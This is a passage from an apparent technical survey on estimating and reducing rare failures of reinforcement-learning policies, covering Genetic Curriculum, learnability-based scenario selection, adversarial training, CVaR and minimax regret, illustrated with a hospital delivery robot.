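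In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the model under test, not from altered versions of it. They pause at intervals and give more of the remaining samples to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. This resembles restarting a driving simulation from its near misses, and it depends on recognising those answers early.

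Many of these estimates are for a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), for instance, defines risk as the probability of a harmful answer to a given query. To get a failure probability for a service, the developer still has to weight each query's risk by how often users send that query.

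## How can a policy be trained to fail less often?

When 5% of floors are wet, the careful delivery policy falls about once in 2,000 runs. If it trains for another 10,000 runs, only about five will end in a fall. A policy that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many runs to produce the same five failures, so each further improvement takes longer.

Song and Schneider observe that the last 10% of scenarios are often much harder to learn than the first 90%. One reason is that they are rare. Another is that by the time the policy has learned the rest, training has usually settled near a local optimum that suits the common scenarios, so a small change that helps in a rare scenario may do harm in others. A larger penalty for failure makes each failure count for more but doesn't give the policy more failures to learn from, so most remedies change the training distribution.

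### Breeding scenarios from failures

Song and Schneider's method, Genetic Curriculum, uses a genetic algorithm, which searches by recombining the best candidates found so far. Here the best candidates are scenarios that the policy fails. Each scenario is a sequence of numbers, (z₀, z₁, z₂, …), that replaces the output of the simulator's random number generator. In each round of training, the method does the following:

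1. Generate 100 random scenarios.
2. Run the current policy on them and add the ones it fails to a training set.
3. Pick pairs of failed scenarios as parents, favouring short sequences, and swap a random section of one with a random section of the other. Repeat until there are 100 new scenarios.
4. Give each new scenario a 10% chance of mutating, which means swapping a section with a freshly generated random sequence.
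5. Go back to step 2 with the new scenarios, until the training set is full (300 scenarios for the two-legged robots in BipedalWalker and 100 for the other tasks).
6. Train the policy on this set, then empty it and start again.

Suppose the delivery robot falls in a scenario with a parked trolley, a wet patch and a sharp corner, and in another with a wet patch, a doorway and a visitor. Swapping sections might produce a scenario with only a wet patch and a sharp corner. If the robot still falls, the trolley, the doorway and the visitor were probably irrelevant. Favouring short sequences helps to remove such details. (The formula printed in the paper, 1/(L_max − L + 1) for a sequence of length L, favours long sequences instead. This is probably a misprint, since the explanation depends on favouring short ones.)

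The sequences can also grow when the policy needs more complicated challenges. In the experiments, they ranged from 20 to 300 numbers. Methods that describe every scenario with the same small number of parameters can't do this.

The algorithm still needs some failures to start from. Song and Schneider chose a population of 100 because it was about the smallest that would contain two or three failures. But their final LunarLander policies fail in only 0.64% of scenarios, so 53% of random batches of 100 would contain no failures. Finding two or three would take about 400 scenarios, and more if the policy were more reliable.

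### Five tasks and eight other methods

Song and Schneider compared Genetic Curriculum with eight other methods on five simulated tasks: LunarLander, BipedalWalkerHardcore, BipedalWalkerSystem, Hopper, and Walker. In BipedalWalkerSystem, a two-legged robot follows a fixed course and its motors can lose power. In Hopper and Walker, a legged robot carries a load and can also lose motor power. It fails if the load touches the ground.

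The eight methods were the base algorithm alone, four kinds of adversarial training, two methods that adapt a fixed-length description of the scenario, and POET, which evolves scenarios and trains several agents together. The table shows failure rates with standard errors.

| Task | Base algorithm | Best of the other seven methods | Genetic Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 10.20% ± 0.71 | 11.00% ± 1.27 | 3.96% ± 0.37 |
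| BipedalWalkerSystem | 3.62% ± 0.58 | 2.85% ± 0.40 | 2.16% ± 0.45 |
| LunarLander | 5.19% ± 1.20 | 2.24% ± 0.90 | 0.64% ± 0.02 |
| Walker | 4.31% ± 1.00 | 3.85% ± 0.41 | 2.35% ± 1.11 |
| Hopper | 12.99% ± 3.52 | 8.69% ± 6.57 | 7.30% ± 2.79 |

Genetic Curriculum had the lowest failure rate on every task. The base algorithm failed 1.7 to 8.1 times as often, which Song and Schneider round to 2 to 8 times. The improvement over the base algorithm is clear on LunarLander and BipedalWalkerHardcore, although the second result comes from only three training runs per method. On Walker and Hopper, the improvement is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be luck.

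Among the comparison methods, one kind of adversarial training failed in 74% to 91% of scenarios on four of the five tasks, and POET failed every scenario on BipedalWalkerSystem. Song and Schneider blame adversaries that become too strong to learn from and, for POET, too little variety in training. But they used one setting of each adversarial method for all five tasks, so tuning them for each task might have helped. The base algorithm is a more informative comparison than a method that fails most of the time.

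The main comparison gives each method the same number of policy updates but doesn't count the extra runs Genetic Curriculum needs to find failures. Song and Schneider therefore also counted every simulator step on LunarLander. Genetic Curriculum was slower at first but overtook the other methods they plotted.

### Why random failures made a bad curriculum

Song and Schneider removed parts of the method one at a time on BipedalWalkerHardcore to find out which ones matter. They also measured the genetic distance between successive training scenarios, which is the fewest values one must change, add or delete to turn one scenario into the next.

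| Training scenarios | Failure rate | Average genetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random (base algorithm) | 10.2% | 22.65 |
| Genetic Curriculum | 4.0% | 10.60 |
| Without mutation | 8.5% | 10.44 |
| Without crossover | 17.6% | 20.92 |
| Failures found at random | 24.5% | 23.34 |
| One failed scenario per round | 33.3% | 0 |

Training on randomly found failures more than doubled the failure rate. Song and Schneider argue that a policy can transfer what it learns between similar scenarios, but randomly found failures have little in common. Crossover makes scenarios similar by having them share sections, and mutation keeps them varied. Without mutation, the search can only rearrange the sections it began with. Training on one scenario at a time, which gives no variety, did worst.

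This account fits most of the table, but it doesn't explain why training on random failures gave a failure rate of 24.5%, while training on ordinary random scenarios gave 10.2% at almost the same genetic distance. The policy probably loses some skills because a training set of failures leaves out everything it already does well. Genetic Curriculum also trains only on failures, so the similarity of its scenarios must more than make up for this loss. The ablation has no standard errors, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

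Song and Schneider also trained new policies from scratch on scenarios that a finished policy consistently failed. The new policies learned to solve them, so the scenarios were solvable, and the difficulty was finding one policy that could solve them all.

### Training on failures changes the objective

A policy that trains on scenarios in proportion to how often it fails them is no longer minimising its failure probability over the test distribution. The delivery robot, for example, fails in 1% of dry runs and 20% of wet ones, or 1.95% overall when 5% of floors are wet. About half its failures happen on wet floors, so about half its training runs would be on wet floors too.

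Suppose an update lowers the wet-floor failure rate to 15% but raises the dry-floor rate to 2%. On the training set, the average failure rate falls from 10.7% to 8.7%. In the hospital, it rises from 1.95% to 2.65%.

Importance sampling can correct this in training as well as in testing. If q(ψ) is the probability of scenario ψ in the new training mix, multiplying each update by p_test(ψ)/q(ψ) restores the original objective on average. In the example, a wet run gets a weight of about 0.1 and a dry run about 1.95. With the success rate as the return, the bad update now scores as worse. The robot still gets about ten times as many wet runs as it would under the test distribution, so its estimate of how to improve on wet floors is less noisy.

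As in testing, the correction fails where q is zero. If the training set contains only failures, q is zero for any scenario that the policy always solves. Mixing in ordinary scenarios fixes this. Using the correction with Genetic Curriculum would also require the probability that crossover and mutation produce each scenario, which is hard to calculate.

A developer may not want to apply the correction throughout training, because corrected updates point in the same direction on average as ordinary ones and so can lead to the same local optimum. An uncorrected curriculum may push the policy out of that optimum. It seems reasonable to train on a shifted mix of scenarios, then choose among saved versions of the policy by their failure rates on the test distribution. If one policy can succeed in every scenario, it is optimal under any scenario weights, including the shifted ones.

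### Choosing scenarios the policy sometimes solves

A scenario that the policy always fails may also be a poor place to practise, because a policy that never succeeds has no successful attempts to learn from. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, score each scenario by

p(1 − p)

where p is the policy's current success rate there. They call this score learnability. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

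To see where the formula comes from, suppose a single number θ controls the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of p with respect to θ is then p(1 − p), so a small increase in θ raises the success rate most when p is 50%.

| Success rate p | Failure rate 1 − p | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

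The two scores rank scenarios in the same order as long as the policy succeeds at least half the time. Their rankings differ for scenarios that it usually fails, especially unsolvable ones, which get the highest possible failure score but a learnability of zero. Rutherford and colleagues tried choosing scenarios by failure rate in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot finding its way past obstacles. This worked well when they allowed only solvable scenarios, but badly when unsolvable ones were included.

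Sampling For Learnability, a method by Rutherford and colleagues, periodically runs the policy on thousands of random scenarios and keeps those with the highest learnability scores. The policy then trains on a selection of these, sometimes mixed with new random ones. Several earlier methods try to choose scenarios with high regret, but they use approximations because regret is hard to calculate. Rutherford and colleagues found that these approximations mostly picked scenarios the policy had already mastered. The policy's average success rate was between 84% and 97% on the sets chosen by the earlier methods, compared with about 50% on those chosen by Sampling For Learnability.

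The effect on average failure probability was smaller than this contrast suggests. With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods had similar average success over 10,000 random solvable scenarios. Sampling For Learnability mainly did better on the scenarios that were hardest for each method. With four robots sharing the space, it also did clearly better on average.

Sampling For Learnability can also miss rare failures. If a dangerous scenario occurs once in 10,000 draws, a sample of 5,000 has only a 39% chance of containing it. A scenario with a 99% success rate will also usually score zero if the policy tries it only ten times, because there is a 90% chance that all ten attempts succeed. Rutherford and colleagues could do many extra runs because their simulators are very fast.

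The p(1 − p) score requires every run to count as a success or a failure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends it to tasks with other kinds of return. The extended score is the standard deviation of the returns in a scenario, multiplied by a bell curve that is highest when the scenario's average return is close to the average over all the stored scenarios. The bell curve is necessary because returns can also vary widely in scenarios where the policy does very badly.

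Monette and colleagues also replace the fixed rule for picking scenarios with learned probabilities that shift towards high-scoring scenarios as the policy trains. They prove that a simplified version converges if the score is regret or the negative of the return, but they have no proof for learnability. Even the simplified version converges to a policy for a mix weighted towards hard scenarios, which isn't the same as minimising average failure over p_test.

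Neither learnability nor regret was the best score in every environment. On XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of small puzzles, the new method considerably outperformed earlier ones, but only when it used learnability as its score. On Minigrid mazes, where regret could be calculated exactly, using regret produced the most robust policies.

### Is an easy start enough?

Curricula often begin with easy scenarios, so a policy may do better because of the easy start rather than how later scenarios are selected. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested this with 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs for each combination. A robot succeeds if it covers a minimum distance without falling. Eight numbers describe the terrain, including slope, step height and gap width, and a difficulty setting shrinks these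 features towards flat ground.

Two of the methods use no selection. One trains on random terrain at a tenth of full difficulty, and the other picks a random difficulty for each terrain. The table shows success rates for the Go1 and Barkour robots on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on types of terrain that no method trained on.

| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, new types | Barkour, random | Barkour, new types |
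|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, a tenth of full difficulty | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Selected by p(1 − p) from full difficulty | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| Selected by p(1 − p), easy start | 57.0% | 41.4% | 59.9% | 37.2% |

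On random terrain, easy training alone did about as well as the terrain curriculum, a standard method for legged robots. The curriculum makes the terrain harder once at least half the simulated robots succeed on it, and easier if they cover too little ground. On new types of terrain, the curriculum beat easy training by 7 percentage points on Go1 and more than 14 on Barkour. An easy start seems to explain most of the gain on terrain similar to the training terrain, while adjusting the difficulty helps the robot cope with unfamiliar terrain.

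Training on full-difficulty terrain was never among the best methods, even when the test used the same terrain. Matching p_train to p_test can therefore be a poor way to reduce failures on p_test, at least within a limited training budget. The policies for Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training stopped.

Gilewicz and colleagues use the p(1 − p) score in a replay system that, unlike Sampling For Learnability, doesn't regularly rebuild its selection from a large random sample, so their results don't test that method directly. The version with an easy start also makes old terrain harder, so the easy start may not account for all of its advantage.

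These robots also fail far more often than the policies that Song and Schneider wanted to improve. Some of Go1's failures are unavoidable because its instructions include turns, so even a robot that followed them perfectly would cover the required distance in only about 70% of runs. The robot closest to having a reliable policy, W01-TEK, failed in 15.5% of runs on the easier random terrain after full-difficulty training, 9.8% after easy training and 8.8% with the best curriculum. Easy training gave most of the reduction there too. The study didn't include Genetic Curriculum, and none of its results show what would help a policy that already succeeds 99% of the time.

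### Practising where runs are lost

In a long task, a policy may rarely reach the part where it usually fails. Slay the Spire 2 is a card game in which a player builds a deck while fighting through three acts. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports an early measurement in which the final boss accounted for 59% of a policy's losses but only 7% of its decisions.

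Chen and Xie start about half of training episodes from saved points in earlier games. They group these points into twelve situations: the start of each act, and the start of each of three kinds of fight in each act. Situations where more complete games end get more of these restarts. A loss in a fight counts 65% towards that fight and 35% towards the start of its act, because a badly built deck may have caused the loss. Within a situation, the method favours saved points with uncertain outcomes by weighting them based on q(1 − q), where q is the estimated chance of losing.

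They also give an example in which counting losses leads to practising the wrong stage of a game. The game has two stages, which the policy wins with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. It must win both, so it wins 30% of games. It loses 40% of games in stage one and 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, in stage two, so going by losses, it should practise stage one. But raising the first probability by 0.05 gives a success rate of 0.65 × 0.5, or 32.5%. Raising the second by the same amount gives 0.6 × 0.55, or 33%, so stage two is the better one to practise.

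The loss count is misleading because every game reaches stage one, but only 60% reach stage two. Dividing losses by visits corrects for this and shows that the policy loses 40% of the time in stage one and 50% in stage two. The same rule works for any number of independent stages if practice raises each success probability equally. In reality, some stages are harder to improve than others, and a developer can only find out which ones by trying.

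A loss may also result from a mistake made much earlier. Chen and Xie replayed the whole third act 12 times for each of 125 games that one policy had lost at the final bosses. In 72% of these games, all 12 replays were lost. Twelve losses don't prove that a game was hopeless, since a policy with a 5% chance of winning would lose all twelve 54% of the time. But in many of these games the deck from the first two acts was probably too weak, and the loss count attributes none of these losses to those acts.

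To test the method, Chen and Xie trained 18 policies from scratch, using two of the game's characters, three random starting networks for each, and three ways of choosing where episodes begin. Each policy then played the same 1,024 new games.

| Where training episodes begin | Regent, games won | Silent, games won |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the start of the game | 6.97% | 5.57% |
| Half restarts, spread evenly over situations | 6.97% | 5.21% |
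| Half restarts, in proportion to losses | 10.55% | 5.60% |

For Regent, distributing restarts in proportion to losses worked better than spreading them evenly for all three starting networks, by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. For Silent, it made almost no difference. Three starting networks per character are too few to say how large the benefit usually is, and these policies still lose about nine games in ten.

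More practice at the point of failure can even do harm. In another experiment, Chen and Xie restarted training from the second of two final bosses, repeated each fight four times and added a reward for its outcome. Regent then won 102 times out of 1,024, compared with 138 after ordinary continued training, while the wins of another character, Ironclad, hardly changed. Since the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show which caused the drop.

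Chen and Xie don't correct for the change in starting points, so they call each restart update a heuristic step towards a higher win rate. They always measure the win rate on complete games from the ordinary start, which is the right way to evaluate any curriculum of this kind.

### Practising in states that may be unsafe

A curriculum can also use uncertainty about safety to select what the policy practises. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) train a policy in the usual way, then record 1,000 runs and mark each as safe or unsafe. A neural network compresses the image of each state into a few numbers, so that similar states are close together. The method then draws a strict and a lenient boundary around the states that seem safe.

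States between the boundaries are "tentatively unsafe", and the policy needs more training there. If the simulator can start a run from any state, an expert can place the agent directly in one of these states. Otherwise, the method trains the policy from starting states whose recorded runs passed close to them.

Prashant and Easwaran tried this on Ant, a four-legged robot, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. They report lower and upper bounds on the probability that the policy breaks the safety rules after further training.

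| Further training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Genetic Curriculum | 14% to 45% | 6% to 24% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
| Prashant and Easwaran's method | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

Their method gave the narrowest range on both tasks and the lowest upper bound, but a narrow range doesn't mean that a policy fails less. On CartPole, the true failure rate for Genetic Curriculum could be anywhere from 6% to 24%, so its policy might be safer than theirs. Measuring the policies' failure rates on the same large set of new runs would show which is safer.

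The formula behind the bounds also seems too optimistic. For N runs with k violations, a boundary with m adjustable numbers and an allowed error probability δ, it is

ε ≥ (1/N) [k + m − 1 + √(2k ln(1/δ) + 2(m − 1) ln(1/δ))]

With no violations and one adjustable number, this formula gives a bound of zero, however few runs there are. The theorem that Prashant and Easwaran derive it from gives about ln(1/δ)/N instead, which is 0.7% for their 1,000 runs and δ of 0.001. The formula leaves out a similar term in other cases too, so the true guarantees are probably weaker than those in the table.

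The guarantee also assumes that the recorded runs are representative of deployment and that every starting state is safe. Prashant and Easwaran suggest removing unsafe starting states from training, but the test still has to include them if the policy will encounter them in deployment. A developer who only needs an overall failure rate can train on the generated scenarios, then run the finished policy on fresh scenarios from p_test and calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound, which doesn't depend on where the boundaries are.

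## When is average failure probability the wrong measure?

Suppose the hospital tests two more policies for its delivery robot, with 5% of the runs on wet floors. Policy C fails in 2% of runs on both wet and dry floors. Policy D never fails on dry floors but fails in 20% of runs on wet ones. D has the lower average failure probability, 1% against 2%, but on wet floors, the worst scenario, it fails ten times as often as C.

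In 1,000 deliveries, C fails about 20 times and D about 10, but whether D is better depends partly on which wards have the failures. If cleaners mop every corridor equally often, each ward has half as many failed deliveries under D as under C. If all the wet floors are instead outside one ward next to the kitchens, which receives 50 of the 1,000 deliveries, D's average failure probability is still 1%, but that ward has about ten failures under D compared with one under C. The other wards together have about 19 failures under C and none under D.

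Failures can also cluster on a few days. If the floors are wet all day on one day in 20, and the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, D fails about 20 times on each wet day and never on the others. Staff who can redo two deliveries every day may not be able to redo 20 in one day.

D's advantage also depends on the share of wet floors. If more than 10% are wet, D has the higher average failure rate too. At 30%, D fails in 6% of runs, while C still fails in 2%, as it does at any share. A hospital that doesn't trust its survey of the floors therefore has a reason to choose C even if it cares only about the total number of failures.

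### The worst case in a set

A robust Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities P, only a set 𝒫 that contains them. The aim is to solve

maximise over π: min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ]

This is the usual worst-case meaning of robustness, which Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, also use for their set of benchmarks. The version for failures is

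minimise over π: max_{ψ ∈ Ψ} f(ψ)

where Ψ is a set of scenarios and f(ψ) is the policy's failure probability in scenario ψ. C scores 2% and D scores 20%.

The set Ψ replaces p_test, so the developer has to list the scenarios that could occur but not how often each one does. For any mix of the listed scenarios, the policy's failure probability in use can't exceed its worst-case score.

It is hard to decide where the list should end. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) points out that it isn't clear how to obtain these sets. If the hospital adds a burst pipe that floods the corridor once in ten years, and C and D always fail in a flood, both now score 100%. A third policy that moves very slowly might get through half the floods but miss its deadline in 30% of ordinary runs. It would rank above both with a score of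 50%. Rutherford and colleagues likewise criticize robust methods in general as overly conservative and too focused on unsolvable scenarios.

The worst-case score also depends on how much detail a scenario includes. Suppose D always falls when a puddle lies on a corner, as it does on a fifth of wet floors, and never falls otherwise. D's worst case is 20% if ψ records only "wet" or "dry", but 100% if ψ also records where the puddle is. Its average is 1% either way. Song and Schneider's scenarios include the simulator's whole random sequence, so a policy whose own actions aren't random always gets the same result in a given scenario. Any such policy that ever fails, including C, has a worst case of 100%.

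Testing the worst case also takes many more runs, because each scenario needs its own bound. At 95% confidence, 149 runs without a failure are enough to show that the average failure probability is at most 2%. Showing that the failure probability is at most 2% in every one of 1,000 scenarios takes about 490,000 failure-free runs in total.

### Searching for scenarios that defeat a policy

If the set of scenarios is too large to test one by one, a tester can search it for failures. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues did this with agents that had to find a goal in a 3D maze from a first-person view. Such agents had recently matched people's average performance on randomly generated mazes. By adjusting the structure of the mazes, the researchers found some, including surprisingly simple ones, in which the agents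 failed to reach the goal. Other agents, even those with very different network architectures, also failed in these mazes. This suggests that the failures came from something the agents had in common, such as the mazes they trained on.

A search like this shows that failures exist, but not how common they are. A maze that an agent fails to solve might come up once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. Uesato and colleagues could estimate a failure probability from their search only because they knew how likely they were to pick each starting condition. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist, since a better search might have found some.

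Rare failures can still matter if they show that a policy has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) describes a maze in which a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to that corner fails about 1% of the time. A mouse that looks for the cheese but gets lost in 1% of mazes has the same failure probability. But if someone later puts the cheese in other places, the mouse that runs to the corner will fail nearly every time, while the one that looks for the cheese will do about as well as before.

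The average is also a poor guide if someone will try to make the policy fail. An article on the AI research site AIhub describes game-playing policies that did well against ordinary and random opponents but extremely badly against opponents trained to beat them, even though those opponents didn't look difficult to humans. No fixed p_test describes this, because the opponent chooses the scenarios after studying the policy. For example, a prankster who notices that D slips on water will wet more floors, raising the share of wet floors above 5%.

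### Training against an adversary

A developer can also build the opponent into training. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), treat unexpected friction or weight as an extra force on the robot, and train a second agent to apply such forces. In one task, this adversary pushes the foot of a hopping robot. In another, it pushes both feet of a walking one. Its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, so if μ is the robot's policy and ν is the adversary's, the objective is

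maximise over μ: min_ν R(μ, ν)

where R is the robot's expected return. Training alternates between the two. The robot practises against a fixed adversary for a while, then the adversary practises against a fixed robot.

The developer has to specify where the adversary can push and how hard, instead of specifying p_test. Pinto and colleagues present the force limit as a way to make the robot train on its worst runs, where a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller and worse fraction of runs. But no formula converts the force into that fraction. A robot that withstands the adversary's pushes in simulation may be sturdier than one that doesn't, but its developer still can't say how often it will fall in a hospital.

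If training reaches an equilibrium, no adversary within the limit can push the robot's return below the equilibrium value. Pinto and colleagues don't prove that training reaches one. They trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with ordinary TRPO. RARL had the higher average reward on four of five tasks even when nothing disturbed the robot, and the two were about equal on the easiest task, balancing a pole.

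The limit on the adversary's force has to suit the task. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable, and that an extremely strong one can always stop the robot, so the robot never learns what success requires. This may have happened in Song and Schneider's comparison.

Tessler and colleagues let the adversary interfere with the robot's actions, and propose two versions:

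- With probability α, the adversary's action replaces the robot's.
- The robot carries out a mixture, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is its own action and ā is the adversary's.

Suppose the policy commands a wheel to turn at full speed forwards (1), the adversary commands full speed backwards (−1), and α is 0.1. In the first version, the wheel turns at full speed, forwards 90% of the time and backwards 10%. In the second, it always turns forwards at 0.8 of full speed. The first is like a series of sudden pushes, while the second is like a constant force, such as the effect of a heavier load.

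The first version is a robust Markov decision process in which α determines the set 𝒫, so the developer has to choose only one number. Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm for this version converges when it can store a value for every state, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. Even a small α can make this version very pessimistic. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 400 in a 40-second delivery, and with α at 0.1 the adversary would choose about 40 of them, doing more harm than any wet floor would.

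Adversarial training can still be useful to a developer who only wants a low average failure rate. Tessler and colleagues found that their policies often did better even without disturbances. Action-robust training also lowered the crash rate on LunarLander. The developer can train with an adversary and then judge the resulting policy by its failure probability on p_test.

### The worst few percent

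Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. For a result Z, such as a return, it is

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ q_α]

where q_α is the value that Z falls below with probability α. In other words, it is the average over the worst fraction α of cases. (Some papers number the levels the other way round. In Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, an α of 0 gives the ordinary average, and the worst 5% corresponds to an α of 0.95.)

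The table applies CVaR to C and D by ranking scenarios from worst to best and averaging the failure probability over the worst ones.

| Scenarios included | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Worst 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Worst 25% | 2% | 4% |
| Worst 50% | 2% | 2% |
| All | 2% | 1% |

The hospital still needs p_test, because "the worst 5%" means the worst 5% of scenarios drawn from p_test. If only 1% of floors were wet, D's failure probability over the worst 5% would be 4% instead of 20%. The hospital also has to choose what fraction to use, and that choice can change which policy looks better.

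One way to choose the fraction of worst scenarios to average over is to ask how much more common a scenario could become. Suppose no scenario will be more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The least favourable change makes the worst tenth of the test mix ten times as common, so that it fills all the runs. The average over the worst 10% is therefore the highest failure probability that such a change can produce. For D it is 10%, the same as if half the floors were wet. A hospital that expects at most a sixfold increase in wet floors, from 5% to 30%, should average over the worst sixth, where the failure probability is 6% for D and 2% for C.

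A developer can also compute CVaR over the worst runs instead of the worst scenarios, and for a yes-or-no failure this reverses the result. Among the worst 5% of all runs, 40% are failures under C (2% divided by 5%) and 20% are failures under D. Dividing both failure probabilities by the same 5% keeps the policies in the same order as the average, as long as both fail in less than 5% of runs. A developer who reports "the CVaR of failure" therefore has to say whether the worst scenarios or the worst runs were used.

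Ranking runs is more informative when Z is a return that reflects how bad each run was. Singh and colleagues train a network to produce 51 samples of the return that might follow an action, then train the policy to raise the average of the lowest ones. They tested the policies on three simulated robots with noise added to their actions. On each robot, some risk-averse policies handled the noise better than the ordinary one. The best setting was the average over the worst 90% of returns on one robot and over the worst half on another, both of which are fairly mild. Training on the worst 5% would have used only two of the 51 samples.

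### Choosing the worst scenarios fairly

Developers can also use CVaR only for testing. Rutherford and colleagues usually found hand-designed test mazes in earlier work, and considered them arbitrary. Their own protocol has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random scenarios that are solvable.
2. Run the policy ten times in each.
3. Pick the α% of scenarios in which it succeeded least often.
4. Run it again in those scenarios and report the average success rate of the new runs.

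The protocol tests each policy on its own worst scenarios. On Minigrid mazes, most training methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, but under this protocol Sampling For Learnability, which selects scenarios by p(1 − p), was clearly better on the hardest ones.

The new runs in step 4 matter because a scenario can look bad by chance. Gilewicz and colleagues simulated 2,000 scenarios in which a policy always had a 50% chance of success, with four runs in each. When they used the same runs to pick the worst quarter of scenarios and to score it, the estimated success rate was 0.19. With separate runs it was 0.49, close to the true 0.5.

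The figure of 0.19 follows from the binomial distribution. With four runs per scenario and a 50% chance of success in each run, about 6% of scenarios have no successes and 25% have exactly one. The worst quarter is the 6% with none and another 19% with one success in four, so its average success rate is 0.19. With ten runs per scenario, the same calculation gives about 0.30, which is closer to the true rate of 0.50 but still too low.

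The bias could lead the hospital to misjudge C. If it runs each policy ten times in every scenario and picks the worst 5%, it would get roughly these failure rates:

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| True rate in the worst 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Same runs pick and score | 13% | 20% |
| Separate runs score | 2% | 18% |

Using the same runs to pick the worst scenarios and to score them makes C look almost as uneven as D. Scoring on separate runs corrects this but makes D look slightly better than it is. About a tenth of the wet scenarios have no failures in the first ten runs, so the test picks dry ones in their place. The score is fair for the scenarios picked, but those may not be the worst ones. More runs per scenario reduce both errors.

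In practice, the same policies often do best on average and in the tail. Gilewicz and colleagues also used separate runs to score their 14 training methods on the hardest quarter of the terrain. On four of the five robots, every method in the leading group on the hardest quarter was also in the leading group on average. The robots differed in how concentrated their failures were. The best method for W01-TEK succeeded on 91.2% of terrain both overall and in the hardest quarter, much like policy C. The best method for Barkour succeeded on 60.1% overall and 51.9% in the hardest quarter. But each terrain was ranked using only four runs, so the hardest quarter probably left out some of W01-TEK's hardest terrain.

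### Comparing with the best possible result

A policy can have a terrible worst case only because some scenario is impossible. Regret allows for this. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, define it as

Regret_ψ(π) = J_ψ(π*_ψ) − J_ψ(π)

where J_ψ is the expected return in scenario ψ and π*_ψ is the best policy for that scenario. A minimax regret policy has the smallest possible maximum regret. If a bed blocks the only corridor, even the best policy fails, so every policy has zero regret there.

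To apply this to C and D, let the return be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. C succeeds in 98% of wet runs, so the best policy for wet floors succeeds at least that often, and D's regret there is at least 18 percentage points. C's regret is at most 2 points everywhere, so C is the better policy by this measure.

The developer has to specify the set of scenarios and know the best possible result in each, which is usually unknown, and the common approximations of regret are unreliable. If the developer finds a minimax regret policy, its result in every scenario in the set is within a fixed distance of the best possible. But Monette and colleagues point out that earlier methods guarantee this only if training reaches an equilibrium, and nothing ensures that it will with neural networks. Their own method gives the adversary a bonus for spreading its choices over many scenarios. A simplified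 version of the method provably converges, but only to a point where neither the policy nor the adversary can gain by a small change.

Even a perfect minimax regret policy can be bad in most scenarios. Beukman and colleagues give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it earns 1, and going the wrong way earns −1. An agent that guesses averages 0 in each maze, while a policy designed for that maze earns 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both. Training cannot lower the larger of the two regrets below 1.

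The other scenarios are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failure, so the regret in them is at most 0.9. An adversary that looks for the highest regret will therefore keep choosing the T-shaped mazes, and the agent will stop practising the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped mazes has a minimax regret policy whether it solves all of the ordinary mazes or none of them. If 1% of the test scenarios are T-shaped, its failure probability is 0.5% in the first case and 99.5% in the second.

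Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, first fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the T-shaped mazes. It then looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret over the remaining scenarios, and repeats this in rounds. They prove that each round keeps the earlier guarantees and never raises the maximum regret over the scenarios that remain. ReMiDi did much better than standard methods in tests where some regret was unavoidable. But they call it a proof of concept, and it isn't practical to continue until the adversary has chosen every scenario.

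### Succeeding several times in a row

A language-model agent that completes 90% of its tasks might fail one attempt in ten at every task, or it might always fail the same tenth of the tasks. Evaluators can tell these apart by repeating each task. The measure pass^k is the probability of succeeding k times in a row at the same task, averaged over tasks:

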